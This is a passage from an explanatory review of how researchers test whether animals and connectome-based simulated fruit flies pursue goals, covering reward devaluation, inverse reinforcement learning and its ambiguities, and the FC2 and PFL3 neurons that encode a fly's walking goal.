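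With a simulated fly, such a balance point may come from the programmer. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) put a model of 172,433 neurons into the NeuroMechFly body. The fly follows odours to their source and steers away from looming objects. As the looming signal rises from 0.05 to 0.28, a hand-written rule reduces the influence of odour on steering from full strength to zero, with half remaining at 0.165. The fly's priority comes from this rule rather than from the connectome, though someone who watched it turn away from food to avoid a wall might conclude that it cares more about safety than about eating.

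### A repulsive cue that became attractive overnight

Devaluation makes something good worthless. *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) describes the reverse, an experiment that made rats want something they had learned to avoid. Whenever a certain metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound, a tube squirted a 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, into the rat's mouth. A second lever was followed by sugar water, and a third by nothing. The rats didn't have to press anything. They soon learned to turn away from the salt lever, and some stayed pressed against the opposite wall.

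After at least 50 pairings, the researchers gave the 12 rats injections that mimic severe salt deficiency, a state the rats had never been in. The next day the levers appeared without any liquid. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it came out, though none had yet tasted the salt in their new state. They sniffed it, nibbled it and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They treated the sugar lever as before and still ignored the third one. Once their salt levels had returned to normal, they partly went back to avoiding the salt lever, again without having tasted the salt solution in the meantime.

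*Dissecting components of reward* (Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge, 2009) divides reward into learning, "wanting" and "liking". A cue's learned value is what past experience with it predicts. Wanting is how strongly the cue attracts the animal now, which shows in approach and nibbling. Liking is the immediate pleasure reaction to a taste, which researchers score in rats from tongue movements and paw licking, as opposed to gaping. The rats wanted the salt lever when it first came out, even though its learned value was still negative.

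The experiment doesn't separate wanting from liking nearly as well. Over 80% of the rats also made "liking" movements toward the end of the lever's presentations, and when the salt solution came back, they made about 40 times as many as on any earlier day. Research on dopamine gives better evidence that wanting and liking are separate. Berridge and Robinson (Terry, not the Mike Robinson who ran the salt experiment) reviewed this research in *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (1998) and tested rats with depleted dopamine. They concluded that dopamine supports wanting, but not liking or learning about rewards.

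To explain the sudden change, Robinson and Berridge use an earlier model that can be written as

$$\tilde V(s_t)=r_t+\log\kappa+\gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

Here $\tilde V(s_t)$ is the attractiveness of cue $s$ at time $t$, $r_t$ is its learned value, $\kappa$ represents the state of the body and brain, and $\gamma$ discounts the value of what comes later. In the state the rat was trained in, $\kappa=1$, so $\log\kappa=0$ and attractiveness depends only on the learned values. If the salt lever has a learned value of −2 and nothing comes later, it becomes attractive once $\kappa$ exceeds $e^2$, or about 7.4.

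If $\kappa$ were the same for every cue, the third lever should have become attractive too, since its learned value was about zero, but it didn't. So $\kappa$ must depend on what the cue predicts, which means the rats remembered the salt lever as a sign of salt, not just of something bad. Robinson and Berridge also think the change required a memory of the taste itself. Insects may have such memories too. *Learning the specific quality of taste reinforcement in larval Drosophila* reports that fly larvae remember what kind of good or bad thing came with an odour. A simulated animal that stored only one good-or-bad score for each cue would keep avoiding the salt lever until it tasted the salt again.

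A new bodily state doesn't change all behavior at once, however. Robinson and Berridge note that in earlier experiments, salt-deprived rats often failed to perform actions that had produced salt until they had tasted it while deprived. Similarly, rats that learned to press a lever for an unfamiliar food while full don't press more when hungry unless they have eaten that food while hungry. *Motivational Control of Goal-Directed Action* (Dickinson and Balleine, 1994) therefore distinguishes two ways hunger influences actions. Cues associated with food can have an effect immediately, but the animal has to learn the food's value as a goal by eating it while hungry.

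### Resets and replays

Adams and Dickinson needed a control group because the same rat can't both lose its taste for sugar and keep it. With a simulation, an experimenter can save a trained fly's complete state, down to each voltage, synaptic strength and joint angle, start two copies from it, and devalue sugar for only one of them. If everything else is the same, including the random input, any difference in what the copies do must come from the devaluation.

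Pairing runs in this way also saves a lot of computing. If $Y_1$ and $Y_0$ are the results of the two copies, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ their standard deviations, and $\rho$ the correlation between them, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y_1-Y_0)=\sigma_1^2+\sigma_0^2-2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_0$$

Suppose the distance a simulated fly walks has a standard deviation of 10 mm. The difference in distance between two unrelated runs then has a variance of 200 mm². For paired runs with a correlation of 0.9, the variance is 20 mm², so the same precision takes a tenth as many pairs. The advantage shrinks in long runs, because two copies that start to move differently soon sense different things.

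Minnick and colleagues tested whether their fly needed its senses to find odour sources among obstacles. They recorded its leg commands as it found the sources, then turned its starting direction by 30 degrees and replayed the commands. The fly reached 2% of the sources during the replay, compared with 94% when its brain could respond to the new starting direction.

The researchers also replayed a task while holding fixed a variable they call valence. Valence is the activity of neurons that promote approach minus that of neurons that promote avoidance. These neurons carry the output of the mushroom body, the insect brain's centre for learning about odours. A fly without a mushroom body could still walk but reached none of three sources. When the researchers held its valence at 1.44, close to the normal 1.41, it reached all three in each of 20 runs. An intact fly with its valence held at 0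 walked normally but reached none.

So valence controls approach in this model. The connectome determines the valence, which is how attractive the odour is, but a hand-written rule controls the steering. The rule calculates which side the odour is stronger on and multiplies the resulting turn by the valence.

The 20 runs all use the same connectome and differ only in their random input and starting conditions. More runs would reduce the uncertainty about this model, but they would not show whether another fly's brain would behave in the same way.

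### What a model needs before it can take the tests

The brain model of Shiu and colleagues has fixed connections, so it can't learn that an action brings sugar or that sugar has become disgusting. If an experimenter gave it a devaluation test anyway, the model would behave the same before and after devaluation. Its behavior would count as a habit by the usual criterion, even though it never learned one. The result would be the same even if the fly the model was copied from had cared a great deal about sugar.

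Asis (2026), in *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model*, made one type of connection in such a model changeable. These 18,674 connections run from the Kenyon cells, which encode odours, to the output neurons of the mushroom body. In each training trial, a connection onto an approach-promoting neuron changes by

$$\Delta w=-\eta\,e\,d\,w_0$$

where $e$ is the firing rate of the Kenyon cell, $d$ is the firing rate of dopamine neurons that signal punishment, $w_0$ is the original strength, and $\eta$ is $5\times10^{-6}$. If the Kenyon cell fires at 50 Hz and the dopamine neurons at 100 Hz, the connection loses 2.5% of its original strength. A separate term slowly restores it.

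After 30 trials that paired an odour with punishment, the approach neurons' response to that odour had fallen from 11.3 to 0.3 Hz. The balance between avoidance and approach shifted by 11.05 Hz for the punished odour and by 1.43 Hz for another odour smelled without punishment. Asis then gave the model a body and a timing-sensitive learning rule, in which dopamine that arrives before the odour strengthens connections instead of weakening them. Punishing the fly when it reached the odour slowed it from 2.14 to about 0.2 mm per second, and reversing the order of odour and punishment restored nearly all of its speed. Both effects occurred in all four cycles. Before each test, Asis reset the fly's brain activity, body and position and froze the connections so that the fly couldn't learn during the test.

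This is progress, but the fly showed its learning by walking more slowly. In a place preference test, it might therefore spend longer in the odour that had been paired with punishment and seem to like that odour.

Minnick and colleagues also added learning to their fly. All 20 simulated flies reached the odour source before training, and none did afterwards. They call this change "devaluation", but they paired punishment with the odour itself. Nothing in the experiment corresponds to the pellet, an outcome that loses its value while the lever stays the same. In the unmodified network, punishment without odour also deterred all 20 flies, because about two-thirds of the Kenyon cells fired even when there was nothing to smell. The flies learned about the odour in particular only after the researchers reduced one class of synapse to 15% of its strength. Punishment then deterred all 20 flies when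 paired with the odour and none when given alone.

Even this avoidance depended on how the researchers read the brain's output. When they used the total activity of the output neurons instead of approach minus avoidance, all 20 trained flies still went to the odour source, although the changes in their synapses were the same.

Learning from reward is harder still. In Asis's model, sugar activated none of the 307 dopamine neurons that signal reward. Another team had reported that most of them respond to sugar if synapses are stronger, but when Asis repeated that protocol, at most 17 responded. For now, an experimenter who wants the simulated fly to learn where sugar is would have to activate its reward neurons directly, so the experimenter would be deciding that sugar is rewarding.

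### A devaluation test for a simulated fly

A suitable fly would need changeable connections that can link its movements to their consequences. It would also need hunger and thirst that fall as it eats and drinks, and the modeller would have to choose carefully where these act. If hunger only changed the sensitivity of the sugar-sensing neurons, it would have no effect in a test without sugar, because those neurons would be silent, and every fly would appear to act from habit. Hunger in living flies must also act elsewhere. *Twists to Classical Conditioning of Adult Drosophila* describes training hungry flies for two minutes to associate an odour with sugar, after which they approach the odour even without sugar. Flies that eat their fill after training approach it less.

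That result resembles devaluation, but following an odour is a response to a cue, and the salt experiment showed that a cue's attractiveness can change quickly. To test an action instead, the experimenter could put the simulated fly on a ball in featureless surroundings, where there is nothing to approach, and proceed as follows.

1. Train the fly while it is hungry and thirsty. Each left turn has a 50% chance of putting a drop of sugar on its proboscis, and right turns bring nothing. Drops of water arrive at random times, whatever the fly does. Continue until 90% of turns are to the left, and swap left and right for half of the flies.
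2. Save the fly's state and make two copies. In different surroundings, let one copy eat sugar until it stops and the other drink water until it stops.
3. Put both copies back on the ball in the same posture. Keep their new levels of hunger and thirst and anything they learned while eating or drinking, but freeze their connections from now on.
4. Give neither copy any sugar or water, and record which way each turns first. Repeat this with 1,000 saved flies, using the same random input for both copies of a fly.
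5. Offer sugar to both copies, to check that the full one refuses it.

The percentages in the table are invented, to show the pattern that each kind of system should produce.

| System | Left turns before training | After training, full of water | After training, full of sugar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Habit | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Reflex | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The reflex fly extends its proboscis whenever sugar touches it, but never learns to turn left. A real result could also fall between a goal and a habit. Perez and Dickinson's theory adds the outputs of a goal-directed system and a habit system, so a fly that was full of sugar and still turned left 70% of the time would fit the theory well. If the full fly still eats sugar in step 5, the devaluation has failed, and its turns are not evidence for or against a habit.

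A goal is most likely to appear after fixed training on a ratio schedule. It also matters that the fly is trained only while hungry, because a fly trained both hungry and full could learn separately that left turns are pointless when it is full. It would then pass the test without any memory of sugar as the outcome. Letting the fly eat until it is full in step 2 allows it to taste the food in that new state, an experience that rats seem to need.

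A goal-directed result would still leave open how the fly produces it. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026), which proposes devaluation tests for AI agents, warns that simple tasks like this have many solutions. For example, the fly might plan ahead, or it might store how often each outcome has followed each turn and multiply that by what the outcome is worth now:

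$$V(a)=\sum_o M(a,o)\,R(o)$$

where $M(a,o)$ is the stored frequency of outcome $o$ after action $a$, and $R(o)$ is its current value. Both methods pass, because devaluation changes only $R$. Stored predictions of this general kind are the subject of *Predictive representations* (2024). They differ from planning in longer tasks, when the experimenter leaves the value of the food alone and changes which route leads to it. A planner that has seen the change can adjust its first move immediately, while a system with stored predictions has to relearn them.

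Before testing the connectome, the experimenter should run the whole protocol in the same body on programs whose workings are known. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* describes an agent with both kinds of process that could serve as a model for these programs. The agent went through a simulated version of the rat experiment, in which food was worth +1 in training and −1 after poisoning. If a program that can only form habits tested as goal-directed on the ball, the protocol or the body would be at fault.

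## Inferring rewards from choices

A devaluation test can show that a simulated fly turns left to get sugar, but only if the experimenter already suspects that sugar is the goal. An experimenter without a hypothesis can instead record what the fly does in many situations and calculate which rewards would make those actions sensible. This method is called inverse reinforcement learning because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a known reward and finds the actions that earn it.

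### States, rewards and choices

A state is the situation an animal is in, such as its position in a maze. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward function gives each state, or each action in a state, a number that measures its worth to the animal.

Animals rarely choose the better option every time, so most studies assume a softmax rule, under which better options are more likely but not certain. For two options A and B with rewards $R_A$ and $R_B$, the chance of choosing A is

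$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(R_A-R_B)}}$$

where $\beta$ is the animal's consistency. If $\beta$ is 0, the animal chooses at random. If $\beta$ is large, it nearly always takes the option with the higher reward.

Suppose a simulated fly picks A over B 73% of the time. The odds are 0.73 to 0.27, or about 2.7, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1. So $\beta(R_A-R_B)$ is about 1, but many combinations of $\beta$ and $R_A-R_B$ give that product.

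| Explanation | $\beta$ | $R_A-R_B$ | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large difference, noisy choice | 0.1 | 10 | 73% |
| Small difference, precise choice | 10 | 0.1 | 73% |
| B is better, perverse choice | −1 | −1 | 73% |

Comparing more options helps a little. If the fly picks A over a third option, C, 88% of the time, the logarithm of the odds is 2, so A's lead in reward over C is twice its lead over B, provided $\beta$ is positive and stays the same. Since reward has no natural unit, the size of $\beta$ hardly matters within one fly in one condition, but it does matter when we compare conditions. If starvation raises the fly's choice of sugar from 73% to 88%, sugar's lead in reward over the alternative may have doubled, or the fly may be choosing more consistently, with $\beta$ twice as large.

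The perverse fly prefers B but tends to choose the option it likes less. This would be odd in a living animal, but it could happen in a simulation if a modeller gave the wrong sign to the connections between the neurons that evaluate food and those that steer. The fly would then turn away from whatever it valued.

### The same behavior from different rewards

The ambiguity doesn't depend on noisy choices. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the full set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Imagine a mouse with three places to be: home, a corridor and a water spout. From home it always walks down the corridor to the water, and then it stays there. If each later step counts for 90% of the one before, this policy is optimal whenever

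$$R_{\text{water}}\ge R_{\text{corridor}}\quad\text{and}\quad R_{\text{home}}\le 0.1\,R_{\text{corridor}}+0.9\,R_{\text{water}}$$

More than one set of rewards fits the mouse's choices. The obvious solution is that water is worth 1 per step and the other places are worth 0. Home could also be worth 0.8, which would mean the mouse likes home almost as much as the water. All three rewards could even be 0, since every policy would then be optimal.

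The general condition is

$$(P_*-P_a)(I-\gamma P_*)^{-1}R\ge 0$$

for every alternative action $a$. Here $R$ lists the rewards of all the states, $\gamma$ is the discount on later steps, and $I$ is the identity matrix. $P_*$ and $P_a$ are tables of where the animal's usual actions and the alternative lead. Oh, in the lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives it from the requirement that the usual action must lead somewhere at least as good as any other.

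Ng and Russell assumed that the animal acts optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They separated behavior into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns rewards into a policy $\pi$, so that $p(R)=\pi$. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. Any reward function then fits the behavior, because we can pair it with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces $\pi$.

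A preference for simplicity doesn't rule out all such explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and some absurd explanations have very short programs. One is that the fly wants nothing and just behaves as it does. Another is that it gets a reward for doing exactly what it does. Each program is only slightly longer than the shortest description of the policy, and no explanation can have a much shorter program, because running it has to produce the policy.

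A sensible explanation of behavior also has an opposite that fits the same behavior. A fly that likes sugar and is good at finding it behaves the same way as a fly that hates sugar and is equally bad at avoiding it. Describing the second fly takes only two extra minus signs, one on the reward and one on the planner.

These results depend on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that a sensible explanation of a person is longer than the absurd ones because it must specify the person's biases in detail, including, for instance, why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. A fly may have fewer biases to describe, so this argument is probably weaker for flies, but the mirror image is a problem for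 any animal.

### A complete record of a simulated fly

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the agent's complete policy, which nobody has known for a living animal. Resetting and replaying a simulation brings an observer much closer to that knowledge. An experimenter could give the fly the same choice from the same saved state a million times, varying only the random input. That would measure the 73% to within about 0.1 percentage points and the product $\beta(R_A-R_B)$ to within about half a percent, but all three explanations in the table would still fit the results.

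Experimenters have to summarise even a simulated fly's policy, because the fly's full state includes the voltage of every neuron. They might describe the fly only by its position and the food nearby. That description leaves out hunger and thirst, so a fly that takes sugar whenever it is hungry and water whenever it is thirsty will seem to choose at random.

The method also produces a reward whether or not the system represents a goal. It would produce a reward for a warm pipe if applied to the heating cable that keeps a pipe from freezing. An inferred reward therefore describes a behavioral goal at best, and is not evidence that the system represents that goal.

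### Ways to narrow down the reward

The usual remedy is to assume that the animal is fairly rational, for instance that it follows the softmax rule with a positive $\beta$, which rules out the perverse fly. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs "normative assumptions" and argue that people must share some, since we often agree about what other people want. The assumption is easy to defend for a living fly, because flies that avoided the food they needed would have left few descendants. It is harder to defend for a simulation, because natural selection has not removed the modeller's mistakes.

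The softmax rule also treats errors as random. If an animal makes the same mistake repeatedly, the method will treat the result as something the animal wants. For a moth that keeps flying into a lamp, it would infer a large reward for reaching lamps.

Changing the surroundings helps in a different way. If we shut the door to the water, a mouse that cares only about water has no reason to prefer home to the corridor, while a mouse for which home is worth 0.8 goes back there. To see why this works under the softmax rule, let $r(s,a)$ be the reward for action $a$ in state $s$. It satisfies

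$$r(s,a)=\log \pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

where $V(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$, including everything that comes later, and $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the chance that the action leads to state $s'$. This form counts $\beta$ as part of the scale of the rewards. Behavior gives us $\pi$, but we can fill in any values for $V$ and get a reward that fits. If the animal then acts in a second environment with the same rewards but different consequences, both sets of equations must give the same $r$. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in 2021 that observing the policy in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discounts, resolves the ambiguity for agents of this kind.

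Predicting behavior in new environments may not require knowing the rewards completely. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews a proof that sufficiently varied environments can guarantee that inferred rewards carry over to new ones, even if the rewards remain partly unknown. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method for choosing which environments to observe and tests the inferred rewards in held-out environments.

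A simulation has an advantage here because an experimenter can put copies of the same fly into a hundred arenas. But the experimenter still couldn't distinguish a fly that likes sugar and is good at reaching it from one that hates sugar and is perfectly bad at avoiding it, because both would go to the sugar in all hundred.

The fly and its mirror image make the same movements, so we have to look inside the brain to exclude the mirror image. The mirror image needs a reversal somewhere between the neurons that evaluate an outcome and those that control movement. In Minnick and colleagues' fly, a positive valence steers the body toward an odour, so there is no reversal at that step. Tracing the signs like this works only if we already know which neurons evaluate outcomes.

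### The temperature that worms prefer

The worm *C. elegans* remembers the temperature at which it grew up. In *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning* (2018), Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues raised worms at 20 °C, with or without food, and placed 80 to 150 at a time on a plate that was warmer at one end. They used three temperature ranges, centred on 17, 20 and 23 °C, and tracked the worms for an hour.

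A worm can't see a map of the plate, so the researchers described its state by the temperature and how fast the temperature was changing. They assumed that a worm tends to keep going as it is, and that it deviates from this to reach better states:

$$\pi(s'\mid s)\propto p(s'\mid s)\,e^{v(s')}$$

Here $p(s'\mid s)$ is the chance of reaching state $s'$ by simply carrying on, and $v(s')$ is the value of that state. They then looked for the values that made the recorded tracks most likely, while requiring similar states to have similar values.

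For worms raised with food, the value was highest at a steady 20 °C. They preferred warming up when they were below that temperature and cooling down when they were above it. They also tended to move along lines of constant temperature. For starved worms, the value was lower at 20 °C than at the temperatures around it, and the rate of temperature change did not guide them toward or away from it. Since these worms had also learned to associate 20 °C with a lack of food, the experiment doesn't separate the effects of hunger and memory.

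The researchers checked the result in several ways. On artificial tracks with known values, requiring similar values reduced the error by 88%. On real tracks left out of the fitting, a model with temperature and its rate of change predicted the worms' next states better than one with temperature alone. Simulated worms that followed the inferred values gathered near 20 °C. None of 1,000 scrambled versions of the temperature records showed the fed worms' two strategies as strongly as the real records did.

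The most convincing check used worms without AFD, a pair of neurons that respond to the rate of temperature change. These worms headed for the cold, and their inferred values no longer depended on the rate of change, as expected without those neurons. However, the method did not capture the worms' sharp turns because the data contained too few of them.

### Mice in a maze

In 2021, Rosenberg and colleagues published recordings of 20 mice that each spent seven hours in the dark in a branching maze with 127 locations. Ten of the mice had been deprived of water and could drink at one dead end. The other ten had not been deprived, and their maze contained no water.

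In *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022) assumed that a mouse's reward at any moment is a weighted mixture of a few "goal maps". Each map gives every location a value, and the weights drift as the mouse gets tired or drinks. They grouped similar paths and kept about 200 from each set of mice.

For the thirsty mice, the program produced one map with a high value at the water and another with a high value at the entrance, or "home". Water was worth more at first, but home was worth more after about six seconds. For the other mice, it produced a home map and an "explore" map with rewards in many parts of the maze. The dead end that held water for the thirsty mice was worth no more to this second group than an average location. This difference is good evidence for the water map, because the program was not given the water's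 location.

Ashwood and colleagues also fitted their model to 80% of the paths, and it predicted the remaining 20% much better than models with fixed rewards did. When they simulated animals with known goal maps, the method recovered the maps. They warn that the method needs over a hundred paths and depends on the softmax rule.

Later papers analysed the thirsty mice with different assumptions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) models the mice as able to switch suddenly between goals. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) uses a small artificial network to track what might trigger a switch.

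| Analysis | How the reward changes | What can influence a change | Goals found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashwood and colleagues | Gradually | Time since the path began | Water, home |
| Ke and colleagues | Suddenly | Current goal and location | Water, home, explore |
| Sheng and colleagues | Suddenly | The whole path so far | Water, home, explore |

Ke and colleagues also let the reward depend on the mouse's previous location, because the spout gave water at most once every 90 seconds. In the explore state, the inferred reward for a mouse already at the spout was 1.0 for leaving and 0.4 for staying. In tests on simulated animals that followed a similar rule, only the version of the model that included the previous location recovered the true rewards accurately. A model built on a wrong assumption about what an animal remembers can therefore infer the wrong rewards, however many paths it is fitted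 to.

Sheng and colleagues tested their model on a simulated agent that gives up on its goal after hitting barriers. Each barrier raised the chance of giving up by 15 percentage points, up to 90%, and the model recovered both the original goal and the one that replaced it. The model also predicted mouse paths left out of the fitting better than the model of Ke and colleagues, with a log-likelihood of −0.65 against −0.73.

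We can't determine how many goals the mice have from prediction accuracy alone. Ashwood and colleagues chose two because a third map only repeated the water map. Sheng and colleagues found that predictions improved up to about four goals, but chose three, partly because the maze has two obvious events, drinking and going home, and partly to allow comparison with earlier work.

The inferred rewards also depend on the formula assumed for reward. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rusu, Praturu and colleagues, 2026) fitted several formulas to the walks of 18 visitors in a museum gallery. The appeal of being near one exhibit appeared to depend on the distance to another only when the formula was based on a curved geometry. To check whether these links were real, the team tested, without using the fitted reward, whether visitors who came close to one exhibit also tended to come close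 to the other.

All three mouse studies tested their predictions on paths from the same maze, with the water in the same place. A mouse that ran to that dead end out of habit would be just as predictable as one that wanted to drink. With a simulated animal, an experimenter could infer the rewards in one arena, move the sugar, and see whether the inferred rewards predict the new paths better than a copy of the old policy does. If they don't, they were only another way of describing the old paths.

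### Mistaken beliefs

An animal may also act strangely because it is wrong about the world. *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (Wu, Kwon and colleagues, 2020) describes a method called inverse rational control, which infers both an animal's beliefs about the world and its reward by assuming that the animal acts rationally given those beliefs. In an example from Baylor College of Medicine, an animal behaves as if some fruits were ripe when all of them are green.

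Beliefs and rewards can compensate for each other, much as consistency and reward differences do. An animal that thinks a fruit has a 50% chance of being ripe, and values ripe fruit at 2, may work as hard for it as one that is certain the fruit is ripe and values ripe fruit at 1. New evidence can distinguish the two explanations. If a glimpse of the fruit's colour changes what the animal does, its belief has probably changed, since ripe fruit is worth as much to it as before.

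In *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020), Kwon, Schrater and colleagues extended the method to continuous movement. They trained a family of artificial agents with many combinations of beliefs and rewards on a steering task called "catching fireflies", then searched for the combination that best explained a given agent's actions. They tested the search on simulated agents because nobody knows an animal's true beliefs and rewards, and it recovered the correct combinations.

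Wu and colleagues also trained an artificial network to forage, inferred its "rational thoughts" from its behavior, and found the neural activity that implemented them, according to Pitkow, a member of the team. A connectome simulation would allow the same comparison between inferred beliefs and neural activity, but it would be a harder test because nobody trained the simulation to act rationally.

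### Comparing inferred rewards with brain activity

There is a little evidence of this kind from living mice. Ke and colleagues analysed mice wandering around an empty arena, with no food or water. They inferred rewards for moving from one behavior to another, such as from sniffing to running, and divided the recordings into five hidden states. Other researchers had recorded the mice's dopamine in a part of the brain involved in selecting actions, and its correlation with the inferred rewards ranged from 0.04 in one state to 0.48 in another. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.3 for mice in the same experiment, which accounts for only 9% of the variation.

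Rewards can also be inferred from neural activity instead of behavior. *Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network* applies inverse reinforcement learning to a network's activity to find what the network seems to optimise. The inferred reward is then used to predict how the activity would change if firing were penalised more heavily. In a brain simulation, an experimenter could test such a prediction by changing the neurons directly. The study also compares three assumed forms of reward, because inferring a reward from neural data, as from behavior, requires assuming what form the reward takes.

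## Finding a goal signal by recording and stimulating neurons

An inferred reward is not evidence that the brain represents a goal. To find such a goal, researchers have to record neurons while an animal pursues something, then change the recorded activity and see whether the animal pursues something else. The best-studied example is a small circuit that keeps a fruit fly walking in a straight line. Its neurons appear in the fly connectomes, so a simulated fly should have them.

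### Flies that keep a bearing

Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, held flies in place on an air-supported ball that turned as they walked. A screen around each fly showed a blue bar that moved when the fly turned, as the sun would seem to. Flies often keep a course by this bar, as they do by the sun, for hundreds of body lengths. The researchers analysed stretches in which a fly covered more than 200 mm, about 70 body lengths, without straying more than 25 mm from its course, and took its average heading over each stretch as its goal.

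The researchers tracked neurons' activity using a protein that glows more brightly when a cell is active. EPG neurons, the fly's compass, form a ring, and a "bump" of activity moves around the ring as the fly turns. FC2 neurons lie side by side across the fan-shaped body, a structure in the middle of the brain. They also have a bump, which moves left and right, and each position represents a direction.

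While a fly walks straight toward its goal, its heading and its goal are the same angle, and both bumps stay still. Over whole recordings, the bar's position correlated more strongly with the EPG bump (0.88) than with the FC2 bump (0.61). If an experimenter fitted a probe (a simple regression that estimates a variable from neural activity) to recordings of straight walking, it could estimate the fly's goal from either group of neurons, and the EPG compass might well look like the better goal signal.

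### Turning the world by 90 degrees

To tell a heading signal from a goal signal, the researchers needed moments when the fly faced one way and was trying to go another. Every two minutes they made the bar jump by 90° and held it there for two seconds, as if something had spun the fly around. The fly typically slowed down and then turned back to its old bearing. During those two seconds, a heading signal should move by 90° and a goal signal should stay where it was.

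The EPG bump moved by about 90° on average, and the FC2 bump didn't measurably move. These results come from only 14 jumps in 5 flies for EPG and 17 jumps in 7 flies for FC2, because the team kept just 7% of all trials. They required the fly to have been walking straight before the jump and to return to within 30° of its old heading afterwards. Requiring a return was reasonable, since a fly that doesn't return may have changed its goal. But if FC2 activity controls where the fly goes, this requirement also favours trials in which the FC2 bump happened to stay. Without the two requirements, 59% of the trials qualified and the results were generally the same. The FC2 bump could also move quickly at other times, so it wasn't too slow to follow the jump.

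### Moving the goal

A signal can match an animal's goal without influencing what the animal does. To test for an influence, Mussells Pires and colleagues made the FC2 neurons sensitive to light and activated them with a laser at one of two places, about half the width of the fan-shaped body apart. The full width represents a full circle, so the two places should produce nearly opposite goals. The team expected the goals to differ by 173°, based on the laser's exact positions.

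They stimulated each place for 30 seconds at a time, alternating between the two. In 16 flies, the preferred headings for the two places differed by 166° on average. Ten control flies, whose FC2 neurons did not respond to the laser, showed no sign of the expected difference.

Many neurons can make a fly turn when an experimenter activates them, but a neuron that drove turning would probably keep the fly circling. These flies turned until they faced a certain direction and then walked in that direction. They took longer to reach it if they started out facing further away from it, and they walked faster once they faced it.

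The angle differed from fly to fly. Each fly aligns its compass with the world differently, so the same EPG neurons can represent north in one fly and east in another, and FC2 neurons seem to use the fly's own compass as their reference. A researcher would therefore have to check how a fly's compass was aligned before reading its goal from the position of its FC2 bump.

### Comparing heading with goal

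To correct its course, the fly has to work out whether its goal is to the left or the right. Twenty-four neurons called PFL3, which receive both the heading and goal signals, seem to do this. Twelve of them send output to a steering area on the left side of the brain, and the other twelve to the matching area on the right.

A simplified version shows how the comparison can work. Let $H$ be the heading and $G$ the goal, with angles increasing to the right. Imagine that each population is a ring of cells at evenly spaced positions $\varphi$, and that each cell adds a heading signal and a goal signal. The heading signal is shifted by 90° in one direction for the right population and by 90° in the other direction for the left:

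$$x_R(\varphi)=\cos(\varphi-H-90^\circ)+\cos(\varphi-G)$$

$$x_L(\varphi)=\cos(\varphi-H+90^\circ)+\cos(\varphi-G)$$

Now let each cell's output be the square of its input, and average over the ring. Each squared cosine averages ½. The remaining term, twice the product of the two cosines, averages to the cosine of the angle between their peaks. So

$$R=1+\cos(G-H-90^\circ)=1+\sin(G-H)$$

$$L=1+\cos(G-H+90^\circ)=1-\sin(G-H)$$

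$$R-L=2\sin(G-H)$$

If $R-L$ is positive, the fly turns right. If the fly's heading is 30° and its goal is 90°, the goal is 60° to the right, and $R-L$ is 2 × 0.87, or about 1.73. Four cells in each population are enough to check this.

| Position of cell | Right population, sum | Right, squared | Left population, sum | Left, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | −0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 90° | 1.87 | 3.48 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
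| 180° | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.50 | 0.25 |
| 270° | −1.87 | 3.48 | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| Average | 0 | 1.87 | 0 | 0.13 |

Without the squaring, both populations average zero for every heading and goal, so the fly gets no turn signal. Squaring gives extra weight to large sums, which occur when the heading and goal signals peak close together. Here the right population's heading signal peaks at 120°, 30° from the goal, while the left population's peaks at −60°, 150° from the goal.

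Real neurons can't fire at negative rates, and they don't respond to strong inhibition as they do to strong excitation, so a square is not realistic. Mussells Pires and colleagues fitted a different curve to recordings from single PFL3 neurons. In their model, a cell's firing rate is

$$r=a\log\left(1+e^{b(x+c)}\right),\qquad x=\cos(H-H_{\text{pref}})+d\cos(G-G_{\text{pref}})$$

where $H_{\text{pref}}$ and $G_{\text{pref}}$ are the heading and goal to which the cell responds most strongly. The fitted values were $a$ = 29.23 Hz, $b$ = 2.17, $c$ = −0.7 and $d$ = 0.63. The curve is almost flat for low inputs and rises steadily for high ones. The value of $d$ means that the goal has about 63% as much influence as the heading.

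In the simplified version, a left cell's preferred goal is 90° to the left of its preferred heading, so $G_{\text{pref}}-H_{\text{pref}}$ is −90°. The fit to the recordings gave −48°, and the wiring implies −67.5° on average. The exact size matters little. With a shift of $\delta$, the squared version gives

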